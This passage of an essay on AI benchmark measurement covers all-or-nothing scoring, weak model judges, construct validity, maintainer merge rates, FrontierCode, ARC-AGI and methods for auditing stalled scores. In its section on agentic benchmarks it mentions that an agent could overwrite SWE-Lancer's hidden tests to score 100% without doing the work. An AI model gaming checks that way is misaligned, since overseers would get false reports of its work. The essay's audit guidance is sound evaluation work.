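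These tests show that the River Crossing failures from six pairs up were the experimenters' mistake, and that a limit on output does not explain the collapse at eight disks. They do not show why the original models failed at three pairs, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of those models.

Newer models still show the collapse, at least when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested frontier models on problems with long chains of dependent steps. On the longest, accuracy was about 1% without tools and 88% when a model could write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools, and compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. That is a reasonable choice for studying reasoning, but the resulting score is weak evidence of what a model with a computer can do.

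### All-or-nothing marking

The marking rule explains part of the collapse. A model that makes 254 good moves in the eight-disk puzzle and one illegal move gets the same mark as a model that writes nothing. If each of a task's k steps succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake fails the whole task, the chance of completing the task is pᵏ.

| Success per step | Score on 10-step tasks | Score on 100-step tasks | Steps completed at even odds |
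|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.001% | 1 |
| 80% | 10.7% | below 0.001% | 3 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 693 |

On ten-step tasks where every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% raises the score only from 0.1% to 11%, even though the model has become far more reliable at each step. Raising the rate another 15 points, from 80% to 95%, adds 49 points to the score and looks like a breakthrough.

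A test of single steps misleads in the opposite way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, the score on a single-step test goes up by less than one point, which many people would call a stall. Yet the model can then complete tasks about ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success.

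Real models do not follow the simple formula closely. They sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, and the same paper found that accuracy per step changes in the course of a task. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the formula fits poorly. They propose instead that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up over a long task, and that the model goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly err. When the second number is 2, it simplifies to

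accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. A chart of these figures would show a sudden collapse, although the model works in the same way at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. They relabelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions would not help, and gave the models an explicit rule for each move so that they did not have to work out the solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of required moves grew, following their curve. The formula also fit most of their other tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is right. But the experiment shows that models can collapse on a puzzle that requires no planning, so the collapse alone is weak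 evidence that they cannot plan.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system of many model calls solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. Each call handled one step, and the system chose among several answers by voting and discarded any that showed signs of trouble. The result shows that a model can score zero on the whole puzzle and still be very good at single moves. People decided how to divide the work, so the result isn't evidence that a model could organise it itself.

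The argument about marking rules predates these puzzles. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many abilities only seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they marked arithmetic by exact match, measured skill jumped from almost nothing, but when they counted how far each answer was from the right one, it improved smoothly. Jason Wei, who led an influential paper on such "emergent" abilities, replied that people often want exact answers, since a nearly correct sum is still wrong. Du and colleagues (2024) later reported that some abilities still appeared abruptly under smoother measures.

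Wei's reply is a good defence of all-or-nothing marking for a customer who needs the whole job done. But tracking whether models are getting closer to that requires partial credit, or at least a record of how far each attempt got. The simulators in the Apple study recorded this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, a difference that all-or-nothing marking would have hidden by scoring both as zero.

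### Graders weaker than the model

A mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms, so some benchmarks use a language model to judge answers. Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, came with a small judge model, Omni-Judge. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problems to make Omni-MATH-2, described in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They set aside 247 problems that an exact-answer judge could not mark properly, such as those that asked for a proof. Five leading models then answered the other 4,181, and both Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini marked the answers.

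The two judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's 4,181 answers and disagreed on 338. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements, set aside those where the problem or its answer key was at fault, and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misjudged about 280 of the 4,181 answers, or 7%, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake.

Most of Omni-Judge's errors came from treating equal expressions as different. In one problem, the answer key gave the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 gave the same sum but simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Both expressions equal 7 when n is 4, for example, and two expert mathematicians confirmed with the help of several language models that they are equal for every n. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because only one of the expressions involved rounding.

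GPT-5's total score barely depended on the judge, because Omni-Judge's mistakes for and against it nearly cancelled out. The choice of judge affected other models more. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did as judge, but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first overall when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

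Suppose a judge rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones. A model with true accuracy p then scores p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g, so a perfect model scores only 1 − f, even if every answer key is right. The two judges disagreed most on the hardest problems, so f may well grow as models start to solve them. In an invented example where g is zero, true accuracy rises from 88% to 92% while f rises from 3% to 7%, and the score rises only from 85.4% to 85.6%. A judge that does not improve can therefore make models seem to have stopped improving.

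A stronger judge can still mark correct replies as wrong. Ballon and colleagues had set aside some problems, including 61 that originally came with an image. GPT-5 replied to 28 of these that it lacked the information to answer, and a manual check confirmed that it was right each time. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies as wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them wrong. Both judges had a reference answer to compare with, and neither accounted for the question being unanswerable.

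### What an average conceals

Even when every answer is marked correctly, the rule for combining the marks can hide large differences between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across the related versions, the same five averaged 85.8%.

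The stricter consistency rule also separates models that otherwise look tied. The top five models score within two points of each other on a single try, and all score 100% if one success in four attempts is enough. Under the consistency rule, they range from 80.5% to 92.4%. With 136 families, that spread is nearly three times its standard error. A developer could therefore make a model much more dependable and see almost no change in its usual score.

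Very different models can have the same average score. Suppose two models each answer 100 families of four questions, four times over, and get 97% of the 1,600 answers right. If all 48 of the first model's mistakes fall in three families, it is perfect on the other 97, and its users can learn which families to avoid. If the second model's mistakes fall at random, it is perfect on only about 61 families, and its users can't predict which questions it will get wrong. The real models' 85.8% suggests that their mistakes cluster to some extent. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

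However, the exam's makers built each family from an easy question that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% probably understates how consistent leading models are on everyday questions.

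## When a sound test measures something narrower than its name

Even when a benchmark has correct items, a fair grader and generous running conditions, its name can mislead people. The score accurately measures performance on the items, but people may take it as a measure of the broader ability the name suggests.

Messick's two threats to validity can lead people to misread stalled scores and scores near 100%. A "software engineering" benchmark made up only of small bug fixes suffers from construct underrepresentation, because it leaves out much of an engineer's job. Its scores can stall while models get better at designing systems. If scores near 100%, a manager may decide that models can do an engineer's job when they have only shown that they can fix small bugs. A benchmark that covers the whole job but presents every task as a screenshot has construct-irrelevant variance, because scores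 also depend on how well models read images. Scores may stall because models misread the screenshots, and a later jump may come from better image reading rather than better engineering.

### How benchmark makers define and defend their constructs

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark papers deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by GPT-4o mini cut these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. One reviewer per paper then answered a fixed list of questions about its construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

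| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition, 37% had a contested one, and 22% had none.

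These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, the average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that corresponds to two reviewers agreeing 76% of the time. The 16% for statistics is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, since it is easier to see whether a paper reports an error estimate than whether a definition is contested. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

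Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they want to measure and state what they leave out, control for unrelated skills, and choose items that represent the whole range of the task. They should also report the limits of any reused data, check for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid.

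The way items are chosen can make a test narrower than its name. About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some items from readily available sources. Some reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it would handle larger ones. Error analysis can reveal the opposite fault, where a test also measures a skill it wasn't meant to. If models fail a reasoning test mainly because they put the answer in the wrong format, the test needs changing, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required a specific format.

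### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

SWE-bench Verified measures how often a model's patches pass a project's tests. People often read the score as the share of real software problems the model can resolve. But an open-source project adopts a patch only if a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the code, agrees to merge it.

METR (2026), a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do, measured the difference. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68 so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the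 human ones would score 100%.

On average, 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21%, or just under a third after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. That standard error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches. With that included, the gap could plausibly be about 16 to 32 points, which is still large.

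METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected valid work. OpenAI's audit found far more such tasks, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The test score overstated one improvement and understated the next. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more, because many of the extra patches worked but were badly written. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not check. The maintainers would have noticed this second step more than the first, even though the test score nearly stalled.

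It is less clear whether test scores exaggerate the pace of progress over a longer period. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The fixes were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average. The result applies to first attempts at small fixes by models that are now more than a year old.

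Some newer evidence suggests a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its index of many benchmarks. These tasks all came from one organisation, so they are also a narrow sample.

### FrontierCode

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to make the score reflect the maintainers' judgement. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own models. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

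The developers divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets. Some checks are automatic. For example, a model must write its own tests, and these must fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the fix cannot detect the bug. A language model grades style, and another adapts the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one on the pylint task.

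One task required adding a function that prints warnings and using it for every warning message in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the other lines the old way. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

Like the hidden name `get_annotation` in the pylint task, this requirement isn't stated in the task description. But a careful programmer might see that "every instance" covers whole messages, whereas nobody could have worked out the pylint name from the issue. Whether the requirement is fair also depends on what the test is meant to measure. It would be irrelevant to a test of whether warnings print correctly, but it is a reasonable part of a test of whether code is easy to maintain.

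Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks from more projects. The next table compares six models' scores on it with their scores on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
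| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The top score of 45.5% is a lower bound on the share of Opus 5.5's patches that clear every blocker, because a patch that clears them all can still lose marks for style. It does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the patches. The marking rule explains some of the drop between versions, since version 2.0 has 43% more blockers. If a model meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, it clears every blocker on 48% of tasks that have seven, but on only 35% of tasks that have ten.

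Cognition has an interest in the results. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) say in *SWE-1.7* that the company applied the principles behind FrontierCode to training its own models, and Cognition advertised the 50.0% in the first paragraph of *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 then fell from third to sixth place among the eight models that Cognition compared on the new version. The fall is weak evidence that Cognition had tuned the model to the old test, which would be a Goodhart effect, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, lost about as many points. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the gain from Cognition's extra training carried over to the new tasks.

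Cognition also published a result that makes its own model look worse, which counts in its favour. But outsiders can't check the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent test.

### ARC-AGI and its long stall

ARC-AGI is a harder case, because its score stayed low for years and people still disagree about why. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, which was far better on most other tests, scored only 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, or 88% with about 172 times as much computation. According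 to The Decoder, ARC-AGI was probably the first benchmark to show precisely when such reasoning systems arrived.

Chollet thinks the stall revealed a missing ability. In his view, a language model without extended reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data, so even a very large model fails when the rule is new. The timing supports this view, since scores barely moved while models grew enormously, then rose when developers changed the method. Models that answer without extended reasoning were still doing poorly on the first version of the test in March 2026.

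The rival explanation is that the format of the test lowered the models' scores. People see the grids as pictures, but the models received them as rows of digits, so a vertical line was scattered through the text. In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 easy tasks in this form. It solved nearly twice as many when a separate program first listed the objects in each grid.

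The models also had little chance to try out ideas. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each task, then selected among them by checking which ones reproduced the example pairs. This method solved 50% of the tasks in a public set. GPT-4o's 5% came from a hidden set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

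The digits made the tasks harder, but they can't have made them impossible, because o3 read the grids in the same form. Limited effort explains more of the stall. Greenblatt's result shows that a system built around GPT-4o could solve many of the tasks months before o3 appeared. However, Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, designed the search. The disagreement over whether GPT-4o had the ability is therefore partly about what the test should measure. It is fair to say that GPT-4o lacked the ability if the test is about what a model can do unaided, and that the usual conditions hid the ability if the test is about what people can build with the model. The jump is also harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on some of the benchmark's public practice tasks.

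The later versions have not lasted as long. In a personal blog post, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz describes the second version as almost saturated when the third came out in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. At its launch, ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported 100% for people and 0.26% for leading AI models. The 100% means that people can solve every game, not that each person solves them all.

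Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found, among other faults, that the models could understand an action's immediate effect but draw the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. This again looked like a missing ability. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

However, the same model's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

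| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, Astra's score depends heavily on the effort setting. With the richer record, it scores 96.7% even at the lowest setting, so the standard harness mostly reveals trouble with keeping useful notes. ARC Prize considers this fair to test because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should cope with notes alone. The standard harness also treats every company's model alike. But human players remember their earlier moves without writing them down, so the harness with the richer record is arguably closer to the conditions they had.

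ARC Prize says that solving ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that a true AGI would eventually solve ARC-AGI-3 because ordinary people can. Even if he is right, a system that is not an AGI might solve it too. Failure would therefore be stronger evidence against AGI than success would be for it, but only if the test conditions were fair. Astra's two scores show how much the result depends on those conditions.

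### Vague constructs and narrower claims

The long argument over ARC-AGI also raises a broader objection, that constructs such as reasoning are too vague to measure. If experts can't agree whether a system that tries thousands of programs is reasoning, the objection goes, no score will settle the matter, and a valid test of reasoning is impossible. The high share of contested definitions in Bean and colleagues' review gives this objection some weight.

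Defining reasoning as whatever the benchmark measures would make the test match its name, but then nobody could ask whether the benchmark was a good one. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) warn that evaluators who confuse a quality with its metric lose the ability to judge whether the metric is appropriate.

A better reply is to make a narrower claim and test that. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They think it is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but that its makers needed to say more about how that performance relates to "logical reasoning". They suggest measuring how much each problem depends on reading comprehension and how much on logic. They also suggest letting models answer with an expression for the grader to evaluate, so that an arithmetic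 mistake would not count as a failure of reasoning.

Even the narrower claim, that the test measures how well a model does grade-school mathematics, can be wrong. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models' scores dropped significantly, probably because the models had seen some of the original problems in training. The original scores had therefore overstated the models' ability, and the researchers could show this without defining reasoning. Even a partial definition of reasoning can help, though. Most people would accept that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning, and an evaluator can test for memorisation.

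Narrow claims are less useful to someone who wants to know whether models can reason in general or replace a programmer. But they can be combined, and they show which experiment to run next. METR tested whether maintainers would merge a model's first attempt. A separate experiment could test whether the same maintainers would merge a second attempt, made after the model had read their comments.

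## How to find out why a score has stalled

A flat chart looks the same whether models have stopped improving, the answer keys are wrong or the time limit is too short. Six checks can help an evaluator tell these cases apart.

| Step | Clean result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the stall with sampling error | Even the top of the error range is a small gain | A large gain hidden by chance |
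| 2. Read a random sample of failures | Nearly all are real mistakes on sound items | A false ceiling well below 100% |
| 3. Read a random sample of passes | Nearly all are correct and honestly earned | A score inflated by weak grading or copied answers |
| 4. Rerun with larger budgets and another scaffold | The same items still fail | Tight limits or a poor scaffold as the main cause |
| 5. Test fresh items of matched difficulty | Every model scores about as well as before | Memorised items as a large part of any score |
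| 6. Probe for memorised items | The model shows no sign of recall | Only the kind of recall that the probe can detect |

The first step needs only arithmetic, and the next two need only the records of old runs. Writing new test items takes much more work. Probes are often easy to run, but they come last because finding no problem with them proves very little.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 items, the best model a year ago solved 405, and today's best model solves 410. The top score has risen from 81% to 82%, and 90 items remain unsolved.

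### Sampling error

Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found a rule of thumb that works on many benchmarks. If two models each take the same test once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is a model's score and N is the number of items. In the example this is 1.7 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.4. The evaluator can rule out a gain of ten points but can't conclude that progress has stopped.

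An evaluator who has the result for every item can calculate the error directly, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. If the new model solves 20 items on a 500-item test that the old one failed, and fails 15 that the old one solved, the standard error of the difference in scores is √35/500, or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give 2.4 points, because it ignores that models tend to fail the same items.

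Averaging repeated runs reduces the error further, because part of it comes from chance in each run. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their scores as separate samples. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

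Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that when a language model does the marking, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect results. The usual standard error formulas leave out this source of error, and in the two applications Messing studied, the true standard errors were two to three times as large as the formulas give.

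### A sample of failures

The evaluator now draws 30 of the 90 unsolved items at random, and reviewers find that 18 of them (60%) are faulty. With a sample of 30, the 95% interval runs from roughly 42% to 75%, so between 38 and 68 of the 90 unsolved items are likely to be faulty. If no model can legitimately pass those, the highest achievable score is between 432 and 462 items, or about 86% to 92%. That leaves room for an improvement of about 4 to 10 points, rather than the 18 the chart suggests.

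This calculation assumes that the 410 items counted as solved are sound and that the model really solved them. It also depends on drawing the sample at random, which OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did not do.

Reviewers should read the model's work as well as the test item, because some faults appear only when a capable model does something reasonable and the grader rejects it. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, they first compared each task's instructions with its tests and flagged 161 tasks. They then had a language model read the failed runs of four agent set-ups, which flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had missed. Engineers checked every flag and rejected the flags on 45 tasks, so people need to check automatic flags before acting on them.

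Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every supposed mistake that a few top image-recognition models made on part of ImageNet. Nearly half were not mistakes, so the test had understated the models' ability. But 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers, so the models still had plenty of room to improve.

### A sample of passes

Auditing only failures biases the corrected score upwards, because it can only turn failures into passes. Suppose the grader had rejected a good answer on 10 of the 18 faulty items. That is a third of the sample, which suggests about 30 such answers among the 90 failures. Correcting them would raise the score from 82% to 88%. Suppose the reviewers then read 40 of the 410 passes and find that the grader accepted four wrong answers. At that rate, about 41 passes are false, and the corrected score falls to 80%, lower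 than before the audit.

If the false passes came from weak tests, the ceiling doesn't change. But if the model passed by matching wrong answer keys, a model that solved those items correctly would fail them, and the ceiling would be about eight points lower than the estimate based on failures alone.

A sample of 40 passes is too small for a precise correction. With four false passes in 40, the 95% interval for the share of false passes runs from 4% to 23%, or from 16 to 95 of the 410 passes. With 20 in 200, the interval would narrow to between 27 and 61 false passes. Even if all 40 had been correct, up to about 9% of the 410 could still be false.

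In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited their own Python benchmark, repaired its faults and re-marked 1,890 stored programs. The new tests accepted 87 programs that the old ones had rejected and rejected 83 that the old ones had accepted, so the overall score barely moved, from 91.0% to 91.2%. If the researchers had corrected only the wrongly rejected programs, the score would have risen to 95.6%. The overall score also didn't show that the gap between the best and worst models had doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 points.

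Some false passes are easy to find without reading anything. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and the reference solution should pass them all. Dan and colleagues confirmed both for their repaired benchmark. The airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, fails the first check. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes any agent that leaves the booking alone, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

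*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that case and offers a checklist for finding others. The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers outcome validity, which means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers how the benchmark's makers report its limits and results. One check is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

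Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. These counts don't measure how much the flaws matter. In WebArena, a test of using websites, flaws inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests and score 100% without doing the work. Flaws can also lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of using a computer, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section.

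### Blind reviewers

Many verdicts are close calls. If a description is vague, the reviewer has to decide whether the model's interpretation was reasonable. A reviewer who knows that a verdict would help their employer's model, or hurt a rival's, may favor that verdict without noticing. So the evaluator should remove the models' names and mix passes with failures from several models.

Reviewers should also write down their own answer before they see the model's, because seeing a proposed answer can bias them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed label for an object in a picture with annotators who did not. On some sets of pictures, those who saw the label were more likely to choose it. The effect was weak or absent on KITTI, a set of driving scenes.

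A language model can do the first reading, but people need to check the items it clears as well as those it flags. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an AI auditor on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a benchmark under development, and the benchmark's makers then read all 34. The makers confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 flags and found several faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer. The software that re-marks answers can also be faulty. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns of scorers that do not follow the benchmark's own marking rules, and recommends checking how many answers the software can read.

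### Item statistics

An evaluator with results from many models can pick out suspicious items before anyone reads them. Strong models should solve a sound item more often than weak ones. If only two of the ten strongest models are marked correct on an item but six of the ten weakest are, the answer key may be wrong. In that case, strong models are marked wrong for giving the right answer, while some weak models make the same mistake as the key.

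*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an assumption behind most leaderboards, that a model's average score summarizes its ability. If that is true, the Rasch model applies, and success on one item cannot be negatively correlated with success on another item or with the total score. Items with such negative correlations are suspect.

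The researchers ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 were invalid. On the arithmetic test GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety test, uses slang to ask for a story about a scheming "bird", meaning a woman. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher for safety.

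The precision figure should be compared with the share of questions that are faulty. In the results that Truong and colleagues used, about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, mostly because the grader rejected answers such as "7.00" when the key was "7". An expert who picked from those 100 at random would have found a fault about 30% of the time. When OpenAI's o1 model reviewed the same questions, 98% of its flags were correct.

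Truong and colleagues recommend using the method with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. If a test covers several distinct skills, sound items can be negatively correlated, and the method may flag them. It can't help with items that every model fails, because they have no correlation with anything, and these may be the items behind the stall. The flagged items are also not a random sample, so an evaluator can use them to find faults but not to estimate how many there are.

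### Larger budgets and another scaffold

In the invented audit, 12 of the 30 sampled failures were on sound items. The model might still solve some of them under better conditions, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench with a different scaffold. Changing one condition at a time helps, because a slow scaffold combined with a short time limit can look like poor reasoning.

Buchanan and colleagues looked for the causes of failure on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired benchmark of command-line tasks. More than half of all failed runs had run out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with the plainer Terminus-2 scaffold. With limits up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mostly because it was slower. Lack of time does not explain the failures that remained for most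 of the models tested with longer limits, because few of their runs still timed out.

A run that hits the limit may not have been close to succeeding. Dan and colleagues tested three models, each in three scaffolds, and the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much output as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold changed two models' scores by less than two points and the third's by 7.5, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

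The evaluator should rerun a sample of passes as well as failures, because rerunning only failures can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 items. It will fail about ten on the first run, then solve about five of those by luck on a second attempt with the same budget and scaffold.

### Fresh items of matched difficulty

Models cannot have memorised items that did not exist when developers trained them. But making new items exactly as difficult as the old ones is hard, as an early attempt with ImageNet showed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original process to collect 10,000 new test images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

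Recht and colleagues concluded that the progress was real and that the new images were slightly harder. If years of tuning had made models overfit to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, but they tended to lose slightly less. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained why the new images were harder despite the matching. Recht's team had matched images by how often annotators accepted their labels, estimating each rate from about ten people. The new images came from a pool with many confusing pictures, so a new image with a high estimated rate was more likely to be a confusing one that had scored well by chance. This is the same selection effect as regressional Goodhart.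 When Engstrom's team asked 40 people about each image, the annotators accepted 85.2% of the old labels and 80.7% of the new ones. After the team corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

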